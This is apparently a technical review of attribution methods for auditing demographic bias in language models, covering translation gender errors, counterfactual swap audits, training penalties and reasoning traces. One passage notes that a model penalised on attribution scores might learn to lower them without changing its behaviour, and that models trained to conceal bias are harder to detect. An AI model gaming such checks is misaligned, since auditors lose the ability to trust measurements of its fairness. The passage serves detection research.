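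Hiding the top-ranked parts of the input and translating again is a better check. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) does this for models that translate speech. Hiding the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of a recording's features changed the gender in the translation in 37% to 47% of examples, and the researchers analysed only those examples.

The contrastive formula needs checking too. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), also about speech, reports that maps based on a simple difference between the probabilities of the two gendered forms correlated at 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps. Maps based on relative changes in probability correlated at only 0.33. The first correlation is probably so high because the probability of a very unlikely foil can't fall much, so subtracting its change makes almost no difference. A difference between logits should avoid this, since it depends on the ratio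 of the two probabilities.

### Ignoring a gender the source states

Attanasio and colleagues studied stated genders in Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and mT0 (13 billion), which are now several years old. They used sentences from WinoMT, a public test set of 3,888 English sentences built from templates. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and has a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in the developer example.

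In Spanish, Flan-T5 gave the right gender for 95% of men in occupations that people associate with men, but only 39% of women in the same occupations. For mT0, the figures were 94% and 12%.

The researchers used integrated gradients to score how much each English word contributed to the translated occupation. When the models misgendered a woman, the pronoun's score was about 14% lower than when they got her gender right. There was no consistent gap for men. (The caption of the table with these figures describes the sign the other way round, but the paper's text and abstract support this reading.) Sentences with "they" showed a similar pattern in Spanish. The pronoun's median score in Flan-T5 was 0.09 when the model chose a masculine form and 0.16 when it chose a feminine one.

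"She" usually had a higher score than "he", even though the models were much less accurate for women. Treating a high pronoun score as a sign of good translation would therefore wrongly suggest that these models translated more accurately for women.

#### Why "The" scored as high as the pronoun

As a control, Attanasio and colleagues also scored the first word of each sentence, "The", which carries no information about gender. They report average scores for 16 groups of sentences, divided by model, language, gender and stereotype. The mean of these averages is 0.21 for "The", 0.20 for the pronoun, and 0.14 for the English occupation being translated.

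The paper doesn't discuss why "The" scored so high, but several causes are plausible. "The" is the first token in the input, and some attribution methods score the first token highly whatever the text. Taking norms may also have inflated its score. The researchers used 16 steps for integrated gradients, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed, and didn't report the size of the resulting error. Or the models may really use the first token for something unrelated to gender.

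Whatever the cause, a pronoun score of 0.20 alone can't show that a model used the pronoun. The 14% gap is better evidence because it compares the pronoun's score with itself, and an excess that affects every sentence equally wouldn't produce it. But the paper doesn't make this comparison for "The". If the score for "The" also fell by 14% in the wrong translations, the gap wouldn't be specific to pronouns. The occupation's score rose slightly in those translations, so at least the scores didn't all fall together.

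#### Using the scores to choose examples

Attanasio and colleagues then tried to fix this by choosing four sentences in which the pronoun had a very low score, translating them by hand, and putting them at the start of the prompt as examples. In Spanish, this raised Flan-T5's accuracy from 65.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.9% for four random examples. In German, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.8%, compared with 67.4% for random examples.

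The full results are less clear. Each example contains a second person whose gender the English doesn't state, so the translators had to pick one. They tried making this person always feminine, always masculine, or randomly one or the other.

| Examples in the prompt | Gender of the second person | Flan-T5, Spanish | Flan-T5, German | mT0, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% | 67.5% | 51.9% |
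| Random | Random | 68.9% | 67.4% | 46.6% |
| Low pronoun score | Random | 68.7% | 64.5% | 60.6% |
| Low pronoun score | Feminine | 72.2% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| Low pronoun score | Masculine | 70.3% | 69.8% | 58.2% |

The headline figures compare the best of the three versions with random examples that had only one version. In the like-for-like comparison, shown in the second and third rows, the attribution scores didn't help Flan-T5 in either language. They helped mT0 by 14 points in Spanish, although random examples had made that model worse than no examples. In German, mT0 couldn't handle the longer prompts.

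The examples changed Flan-T5's gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences as well as its accuracy. With the best version of the examples, the gap narrowed from 35.1 to 19.6 points in Spanish but widened from 1.2 to 10.4 in German. The idea takes little enough effort to be worth trying on a newer model, provided the random examples treat the second person in the same way and the engineer picks the best version on separate sentences.

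### How newer models handle the two faults

Accuracy on single sentences doesn't separate the two faults. A model that translated everyone as masculine would get about half of a balanced test right without using the pronouns. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three versions of each sentence, with "he", "she" and "they". A model passes a pair only if it gets both the "he" and "she" versions right, and the "they" version shows which gender the model uses by default.

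When translating from English to Italian, TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for translation, gave the right gender in 58.6% of single sentences but passed only 36.7% of pairs. Llama 2, the general model it is based on, gave the right gender in 48.9% of single sentences and passed 13.1% of pairs.

The same group tested stronger translation models in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026). The table compares two of them, each with 9 billion parameters and built on Google's Gemma 2.

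| Target language | GemmaX2: pairs passed | GemmaX2: masculine for "they" | TowerPlus: pairs passed | TowerPlus: masculine for "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 43.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% | 89.1% |
| French | 55.8% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 90.6% |
| German | 68.1% | 69.1% | 79.9% | 89.4% |
| Spanish | 72.2% | 73.4% | 87.0% | 92.8% |

TowerPlus was better at following a stated gender in every language, but it was also more likely to assume a man when the source didn't state a gender. An engineer who measured only how well it followed stated genders would have seen steady progress and missed its greater tendency to assume a man.

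The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that carry the pronoun's gender. They ranked attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, by how strongly each attended to the pronoun while the model generated the occupation. They then switched off the top heads and checked whether the gender of the occupation's article changed. In Italian, switching off four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 heads turned 74.3% of correct feminine articles masculine, but only 9.5% of correct masculine ones feminine. For TowerPlus, switching off seven of 672 heads changed 27.2% of correct feminine articles and 0.6% of correct masculine ones. Switching off random heads made little difference.

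This may explain why "she" had higher scores than "he" in the older models. If a model writes masculine forms by default, "she" has to change the output, while "he" already matches it. A low score for "he" may therefore be harmless, and it is best to compare pronoun scores within one gender. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model may instead spread information about "he" over many more heads. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found this kind of diffuse response to masculine cues in earlier translation models.

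General-purpose models show the same tendencies. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, with models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer versions. All the models preferred masculine forms, even for jobs done mostly by women, such as receptionist, though nurse was an exception. Their choices still correlated moderately with Basque labour statistics, so the models seem to combine a masculine default with some knowledge of who does which job. *ConGA* (2026) also found a masculine default in both models it tested.

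Models can also get a gender wrong when the source sentence states it. In July 2026, Manna and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room" into Italian. It wrote the feminine "la governante", just as it did when the pronoun was "she". One example doesn't show how often this happens. But the test with three versions needs only the translated text, so anyone can run it on a closed model, where gradients aren't available.

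### Stereotypes that grammar doesn't reveal

A model can also associate "emotional" with women without making any grammatical error. Gamboa and Lee (2024), in *A Novel Interpretability Metric for Explaining Bias in Language Models*, propose a bias attribution score for such cases. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, such as "Women are too emotional to be good scientists" and the same sentence about men. For each word that the two sentences share, the method works as follows:

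1. Hide the word in both sentences.
2. Record the probabilities that the model gives every possible word for the gap.
3. Measure how far each set of probabilities is from certainty about the hidden word.
4. Subtract the distance for the less stereotyped sentence from the distance for the more stereotyped one.

As a formula,

b(u) = d(P_more, G) − d(P_less, G)

where u is the hidden word, P_more and P_less are the two sets of probabilities, and G gives the hidden word a probability of 1. The distance d is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Because G puts everything on one word, the general formula reduces to

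d² = 1 + ½ [ p log₂ p − (1 + p) log₂ (1 + p) ]

where p is the probability the model gives the hidden word. In the paper's illustration, "emotional" has a probability of 0.9 in the sentence about women and 0.6 in the one about men. The distances are about 0.23 and 0.49, so b is −0.26. A negative score means that the word is likelier in the more stereotyped sentence. (The 2024 paper prints the two inequalities that explain the sign the wrong way round, but its formula and examples follow this rule.)

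The simplified formula shows that the score only compares two probabilities, and its sign shows which is larger. The token scores discussed so far measure how an input word affects an output. Here the group term is the input, and the score measures how much it changes the probability the model gives to each other word. The measurement supports only the claim that the model gives a word a higher probability alongside the stereotyped group or description, which is narrower than Gamboa and Lee's claim that the word pushes the model towards bias.

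For models that generate text from left to right, the method uses only the words before the gap. Any word before the first difference between the sentences therefore gets a score of zero, however stereotyped it is.

The average of b over the shared words shows which sentence the model prefers. Gamboa and Lee tested seven models on 231 sentence pairs about gender and sexual orientation. The models preferred the more stereotyped sentence in 57.6% to 67.5% of pairs, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Words about crime, intimate relationships and helping often had negative scores, including 70% of the crime words in ALBERT, an older English model.

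Individual scores need more caution. For the sentence about scientists, one model gave "emotional" a score of −0.058, which fits the stereotype, but gave "to" −0.048 and "are" −0.034. If grammatical words have scores nearly as large as the word that carries the stereotype, a list of top words will contain a lot of noise. The paper also highlights the highest-ranking of many categories, and some would rank high by chance.

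Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, adapted the score to Filipino, which builds long words from many parts. "Nakikipagtalik", roughly "being intimate with someone", has five. They score each piece and take the average:

b(u) = (1/n) Σ b(t_i)

where t_i is the i-th of the word's n pieces. Averaging probably understates the scores of long words in models that fill gaps, because the other pieces stay visible and make the hidden one easy to guess whichever group the sentence mentions.

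Four models preferred the more stereotyped sentence in 51.5% to 72.1% of 204 Filipino pairs. The Filipino words with negative scores were often about people, objects and relationships, whereas the English ones were more often about actions. Gamboa and colleagues see this as a difference in how models process the two languages. The difference could also come from the sentences, which weren't the same in both tests, or from the software, which translated each Filipino word into English before assigning it to a category.

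In one of their examples, a Filipino model barely favoured "Mr. Reyes always reprimands his female helper" over the version with a male helper. The word for "reprimand" scored −0.0065 and "helper" −0.0032, but two grammatical markers scored +0.0064 and +0.0078. The average over all eight shared words is about −0.00006, which is practically a tie, yet the pair counts as much as one in which the model strongly preferred the stereotype. Anyone using the method should report the size of the average as well as its sign.

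## Testing whether a decision depends on demographic terms

Some models make decisions about people, such as which comments to label as toxic, which applicants to interview or how urgently a patient needs care. The output is a label or a number, so a counterfactual swap directly measures how much it depends on a demographic term. When there are thousands of cases and dozens of terms, attribution scores can help testers choose which cases to test.

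### The audit procedure

1. List the demographic terms that appear in the inputs, including pronouns, titles, names and group names. Write down where the decision may legitimately depend on them.
2. Run an attribution method on every case, with the model's decision as the output to explain, and keep the scores of the listed terms.
3. Rank the cases by the largest score on any listed term, ignoring its sign.
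4. Run counterfactual swaps on the highest-ranked cases and on a random sample of all cases.
5. Make control edits to the same cases that change a similar number of tokens but don't change the group.
6. Compare error rates between groups, using cases where the correct decision is known.
7. Read the cases that changed most and judge whether the dependence is acceptable.

The random sample in step 4 lets an auditor estimate the average effect across all comments and check whether the attribution scores help find the most affected ones. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 comments and swaps the demographic terms in the 200 highest-ranked and in 200 random ones. If the probability of "toxic" moves by an average of 6 percentage points in the ranked comments and 1 point in the random ones, the estimate for all 10,000 is 1 point. The 6-point average shows only that the highest-ranked comments are more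 affected by the swap. If the average is 1 point in both groups, the scores aren't helping, and the auditor should use the remaining effort to test more random comments.

Step 6 matters because a model can pass the swap test and still make more mistakes about one group. Wang and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxic comments, then trained another version on data that included copies of comments with the groups swapped. This reduced the average effect of a race swap from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap between the two racial groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed (the false negative rate) grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

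### Reliance and individual unfairness

Steps 2 to 4 follow the method that Wang and colleagues used to test whether attribution scores can find biased predictions. They reduce the scores for each text to a single number, its reliance score, which is the score with the largest absolute value among the demographic terms:

reliance = a_j, where j is the demographic token with the largest |a_j|

If a comment contains "her" with a score of 0.04, "sister" with −0.02 and "women" with −0.11, its reliance score is −0.11. Adding or averaging the scores instead gave similar results in the experiments.

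They then measure individual unfairness with swaps:

IU = | p(original) − average of p(swapped versions) |

where p is the probability of the label that the model gave the original text. Suppose a model gives a comment about Black people a 0.70 probability of being toxic and gives the same comment about white people 0.55. The individual unfairness is 0.15. The label is "toxic" both times, so an auditor who counted only changed labels would record no effect.

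With three or more groups, the formula can miss a difference because it averages the scores of the swapped versions before subtracting. If a comment about Muslims scores 0.70, the Christian version 0.55 and the Jewish version 0.85, the two swapped versions average 0.70 and the measured unfairness is zero. An auditor should record the gap for each group separately.

The researchers used comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They compared Black people with white people, women with men, and Christians, Muslims and Jews with one another, keeping only comments that mentioned exactly one of the groups being compared. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to classify the comments and prompted three instruction-following models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B, to say whether each comment was toxic. They excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering,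 because most of the attribution went to the reasoning.

The 16 attribution variants were:

- three based on attention weights
- plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, each with the values for a token either averaged or combined into an L2 norm
- occlusion with and without signs
- KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered texts
- DecompX, a propagation method that they applied only to BERT and RoBERTa
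- Progressive Inference, which uses the model's predictions partway through the text and which they applied only to the prompted models

### How well the scores found unfair predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether texts with higher reliance scores also had higher individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. Even if the two measures were unrelated, chance would make this average slightly positive, probably about 0.03 for the race data, which has roughly 1,000 comments per combination.

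The table shows the correlations for race in Civil Comments, along with comprehensiveness, a standard measure of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the prediction when the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens are masked. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | BERT: detection | BERT: faithfulness | Qwen3-4B: detection | Qwen3-4B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, without signs | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
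| Occlusion, with signs | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 4.89 | 0.32 | 12.35 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.17 | 9.99 |
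| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

Occlusion worked best on BERT, and gradient methods with an L2 norm worked best on Qwen3-4B. The results for other models, for gender and religion, and for Jigsaw were broadly similar. But detection was much weaker on Qwen3-4B, where a correlation of 0.32 means that the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness, compared with over 40% for a correlation of 0.66. Such scores can help decide which cases to test first, but a low score is not enough to rule out unfairness.

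For every gradient method, averaging a token's gradient values did worse than taking their norm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the direction of a token's effect right. But occlusion, which produces a single number for each word, did about equally well with and without the sign. Averaging combines many gradient values for each token, so large positive and negative ones can cancel.

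The earlier advice to keep the sign in a demographic audit doesn't apply to this ranking, because the swap then shows which group the model favours.

### Why faithfulness didn't predict success

DecompX had the best faithfulness score on BERT but was only average at finding unfair predictions. On both models, integrated gradients with averaging was more faithful than the norm version but worse at detection. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this mismatch. The faithfulness test covers every token, while detection depends only on the demographic terms. The faithfulness test also masks tokens, while individual unfairness is measured by replacing one group with another.

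The second difference can produce false alarms even when an attribution score is correct. For example, if a comment calls for violence against Muslims, masking "Muslims" may greatly reduce the probability of "toxic" because the comment no longer has a target, while replacing the word with "Christians" may leave the probability unchanged. In that case, the model relies on the comment having a target, but not on which group it is.

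A term can also have a low occlusion score even though swapping it changes the prediction much more. If the probability is 0.61 with "Muslims", 0.60 with the word masked and 0.50 with "Christians", the occlusion score for "Muslims" is only 0.01, but the swap changes the probability by 0.11. This is another reason to include random cases in step 4.

So an auditor can't use published faithfulness scores to choose a method. It's better to swap the demographic terms in a few hundred random cases and check which method's reliance scores best match the changes in the model's predictions. The list of terms seems to matter less than the method. Detection hardly changed when reliance on gender was computed from only five pronouns while unfairness was still measured with 222 words per gender.

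### Models and people as judges

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased would be simpler. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mentioned race. They first asked a model whether stereotypes had influenced each prediction. Then they asked it to list the five words that had most influenced the prediction, and counted the prediction as biased if the list included a demographic term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores.

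The last two columns show the average effect of a race swap, in percentage points. A good judge should flag predictions with a large effect and clear those with a small one.

| Judge | Predictions flagged | Effect in flagged | Effect in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked directly | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, listing five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
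| GPT-OSS-120B, listing five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient with L2 norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged predictions that race affected far less than the ones it cleared. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better but missed many affected predictions. The gradient ranking put nearly all the unfairness in the top half. Both judges are well behind current models, so this comparison may not hold for newer ones, but the experiment would be easy to repeat.

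In a small study, the researchers also tested whether attribution maps help people find bias. Six annotators looked at maps for 48 correct predictions, half from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table shows how well their ratings correlated with individual unfairness and how easy they found the maps to interpret.

| Map | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1–5) |
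|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, without signs | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion, with signs | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The map that people found easiest to interpret was among the least useful for finding bias. Four of the six annotators said maps without signs helped them more. With only 48 examples, the difference between 0.43 and 0.34 could easily be chance. The annotators also never rated bias without a map, so the study can't show how much the maps helped compared with reading the comment alone.

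### Choosing the fairest of several models

Wang and colleagues tested whether an organisation could choose the fairest of several models by picking the one with the lowest average reliance on demographic terms. They used seven versions of each fine-tuned model and four of each prompted model, most of which included some attempt to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on separate test data.

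No attribution method worked consistently. Running swaps on the validation set was more reliable and usually required less computation. For the prompted models, it ranked all four versions correctly.

Attribution scores that work within one model can fail when used to compare models, because debiasing changes how a model processes text and therefore changes its scores. The scores also have no common scale. If one model's gradients are twice as large as another's for every word, its reliance scores will be twice as large, even if swapping demographic terms changes both models' predictions equally.

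Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest differences in error rates between groups. Choosing a model on that basis requires a labelled test set with enough cases from each group.

### Penalising reliance during training

If attribution scores can be calculated during training, a developer can also use them to discourage a model from relying on demographic terms. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, introduced a penalty of this kind for hate-speech classifiers. Their BERT classifier flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred as hate speech, apparently because it contained the word "black". To discourage this, they trained the model to minimise

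L = L_task + α Σ_w φ(w)²

where L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, φ(w) is the attribution score of the group term w, and α sets how much the scores matter. Squaring makes large scores much more costly than small ones. With α at 0.1, a score of 2 adds 0.4 to the loss and a score of 0.5 adds only 0.025.

They calculated φ by masking the term, as in occlusion, but repeated this with different surrounding words drawn from a language model and averaged the results. This measures the term's contribution regardless of context. The penalty therefore discourages the model from treating "Muslim" as a sign of hate in every sentence, but the model can still learn that the word matters when combined with an insult.

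Kennedy and colleagues penalised 25 group terms and trained on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They then tested the model on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms, assuming that none of the articles were hate speech. For comparison, they trained another model on text with the terms removed.

| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: share of hate found | News: share correctly cleared |
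|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Terms removed | 63.4% | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms about as much as removing the terms did, but the penalised model found more of the real hate speech. The reduction in false alarms was smaller on a second dataset, where the ordinary model already classified 92.3% of the news articles as not hateful, compared with 95.4% for the penalised model.

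Wang and colleagues applied similar penalties to BERT and RoBERTa with several attribution methods, and chose α to balance accuracy against fairness. The clearest improvement was that false negative rates became more similar between groups for race, gender and religion. The other measures improved less consistently. With an integrated-gradients penalty for race, the gap in false negative rates fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell by about 1 point. The average effect of a race swap fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to minimise that gap.

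Combining a penalty with rebalanced or swapped training data reduced the effect of a swap further, in some cases to almost zero. The paper's table of these results omits accuracy, which matters because a model that gives every comment the same answer would also have an unfairness of zero.

Penalising an attribution score might also teach a model to lower the score without changing its behaviour. To check this, the researchers repeated the detection test on BERT models trained to rely less on race. Occlusion and most of the L2-norm methods still found unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention weights did much worse, especially when the penalty used attention, and integrated gradients did worse after gradient-based penalties. A developer who uses a penalty should therefore audit the model with swaps and with a different attribution method from the one used in the penalty. These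 models weren't deliberately trained to conceal bias, and detecting bias in models that were is harder.

### Controls for the swaps

All these results use the swap as the ground truth for whether a model relies on a demographic term, but language models sometimes change their output after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer to 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

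One recommended check is to compare each swap of demographic terms with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. In one test, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. A paraphrase that changes far more tokens than the swap would therefore make the swap look harmless, and one that changes far fewer would exaggerate the swap's effect.

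The researchers used this control to re-examine an earlier study of medical advice, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant, and all five involved expressive language rather than gender. With 100 patient descriptions, the tests could have missed small effects. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict.

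Measuring the direction of the change is often more informative than counting changed answers. Over many cases, random effects of wording mostly cancel, while a bias keeps pushing the output the same way. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female lowered the logit of "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5 on average, an effect far too consistent to be chance. This shift rarely changed the answer because the two logits usually differed by much more than 0.5.

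The need for a control also casts some doubt on the detection results of Wang and colleagues. When a model is almost certain, any edit barely changes its probabilities, and the gradients of those probabilities are smaller for every token than when the model is undecided. Ranking cases by gradient may therefore partly pick out predictions that are easy to change, whatever the edit. This could explain some of the contrast between 5.02 and 0.09 in the comparison with language-model judges. It would also fit Wang and colleagues' finding that raw scores detected unfairness better than normalised ones, since normalising removes differences in overall sensitivity. An auditor can check this by ranking the same cases by how close each prediction is to 50% and seeing whether the attribution scores detect unfairness any better.

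### What the scores add to swaps

If an auditor can swap the demographic terms in every case, attribution scores may not save any computation. On Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues needed 0.11 seconds per comment for attention weights, which includes running the model once. A gradient took 0.24 seconds, integrated gradients 1.8 and occlusion 4.2. Comparing two groups takes only one extra run, so swapping is faster than any of the methods that worked well. With twelve versions of each text, as in the CV experiment by Keita and colleagues, the eleven extra runs would take about 1.2 seconds, so ranking the cases by gradient first would save time.

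Preparing the swaps often takes more effort than running them. Replacing "he" with "she" is easy to automate, but changing the apparent ethnicity of someone in a long personal statement may require a person to rewrite several sentences. If an auditor has time to prepare only 100 such cases, even a moderately accurate ranking is useful for choosing them.

The auditor can also use the scores to find terms that aren't on their list, like "lacrosse" in the earlier CV example, and test any surprising word in the next swap.

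In some cases, swapping a demographic term produces an unrealistic input. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of emergency care, left out 22 patients with conditions such as pregnancy or prostate problems because changing the patient's gender would make the description implausible. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that in lending, changing an applicant's race but not their postcode can produce a combination that hardly exists in the population. *PopResume* (2026) similarly objects that adding names to CVs breaks the usual links between a person's background and the rest of the document.

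Attribution can still score the word "female" in a description of a pregnant patient. Gradient methods suit this case better than occlusion, which also alters the text. Without a swap to confirm it, a high score is only a reason to look more closely. Instead of swapping terms, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* compares each applicant with a real one from the other group who has similar finances. This avoids implausible people, but the two applicants may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of race.

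### Lending, hiring and medicine

Wang and colleagues worked with short comments and tested one other task, judging the sentiment of 1,000 tweets that mentioned men or women. Occlusion and the L2-norm methods again did well. Loan applications, CVs and medical notes are longer and contain more information that can legitimately affect the decision, so these results may not carry over to them.

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) used the Captum library to find which parts of a loan application influenced several open models. On data from Ghana and Germany, no feature stood out consistently. On US data, the most influential part was usually the loan's ID number, which should have no bearing on whether someone repays. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

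The ID could have scored highly because the models responded to it, or because it splits into many tokens whose scores add up. Replacing it with another applicant's ID would distinguish the two. The models were also poor at the task, and none beat a simple statistical model when the application was in the default format. Several gave nearly every applicant the same answer, which produces perfect fairness scores on some measures. An auditor should therefore check that a model performs the task well before interpreting its attribution or fairness scores.

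In hiring, the auditor also has to check that the model can identify the group that a swap is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues prompted four models to identify the ethnicity suggested by a sample of their CVs. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for the Native American versions and 8% for the White ones. Most of their other answers were that the ethnicity was unclear. If swapping a White version for a Native American one has no effect, the model may be treating the groups equally or failing to detect the difference.

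The medical study by Young and Matthews shows how much the conclusions depend on the control. They gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency patients who differed only in gender and first name, and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. As a control, they also ran the same pairs with the name, age and gender removed, which should make the two descriptions identical. In the last column, a value above 1 means that the woman received the less urgent rating more often than the man did.

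| Model | Rating differs, identity shown | Rating differs, identity removed | Women rated less urgent, relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models were sensitive to gender, because every rate in the first column exceeded the 5% they had allowed for random variation. But three of the models gave inconsistent ratings about as often, or more often, when the input did not indicate gender, so their rates of changed ratings are weak evidence of sensitivity to gender.

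DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man, and removing the identity brought this ratio down to 1.00. An auditor who compared only the overall shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels would have missed this bias, because those shares differed by only 2.4 percentage points, within the limit the researchers had set.

The next test changed the stated gender but kept the first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 still favoured men, with a ratio of 1.57, while Gemini-3-Flash showed no preference. Its bias appeared only when the name and the stated gender changed together, so an auditor who tested only the word "female" would have missed it.

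## When the model reasons in writing before it answers

Many models now write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. Wang and colleagues found that most of the attribution then goes to the reasoning, which can hide bias from an auditor. For example, an applicant's name might lead a model to write "This candidate may lack technical depth", and that sentence might lead it to reject the applicant. The rejection would then be attributed to the sentence, and the name would appear to have had little influence.

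Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain why the reasoning has so much influence. They compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, so any progress has to be on the board. A language model likewise carries nothing from one token to the next except the text. (It does store some internal values, but only to avoid recomputing them from the same text.)

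A name in the prompt can therefore affect the answer directly, or indirectly by changing what the model writes in its reasoning trace. Holding the trace fixed and scoring only the prompt avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but it leaves out the indirect effect.

### Tracing the credit back to the prompt

Suppose a model reads a CV, writes one sentence of reasoning and answers "No". An attribution method gives the sentence 0.7 of the credit for the answer, the applicant's name 0.1 and the rest of the CV 0.2. The analyst then runs the same method on the sentence, which gives 0.6 to the name and 0.4 to the rest of the CV. Passing the sentence's credit back to its own sources gives

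name: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52

rest of the CV: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48

The name had the lowest score in the first map, but it has more than half the credit once the sentence's score is traced back. Hiding the sentence and rescaling the other two scores wouldn't have shown this, because the name would have received only a third of the credit.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* turns this arithmetic into a general method called CAGE. It runs an ordinary attribution method on each generated sentence, with everything before that sentence eligible for credit. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence is

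Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct influences, A² the influences that pass through one intermediate sentence, A³ those that pass through two, and so on.

The researchers tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal credit. With sentence-by-sentence removal on the smaller Qwen model, tracing raised this from 19% to 44%. That measure favours an even spread of credit, which may give tracing an advantage, so the deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons, with average improvements of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. None of these tests involved demographic terms.

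*Tracing the Evidence* reports that its method, VTRACE, improved one deletion score by 29.6% for a model that reasons about images, in a test that altered both image and text tokens.

### Where the multiplication fails

The calculation assumes that shares can be multiplied along a path and that influence is never negative, so a traced share can't show whether a name helped or hurt the applicant. If the name "Emily" made the critical sentence less likely, CAGE would set that score to zero, and the map would not show that the name had helped. The researchers set negative scores to zero because they become unstable when multiplied along long paths, and dropping this rule made the maps much less faithful.

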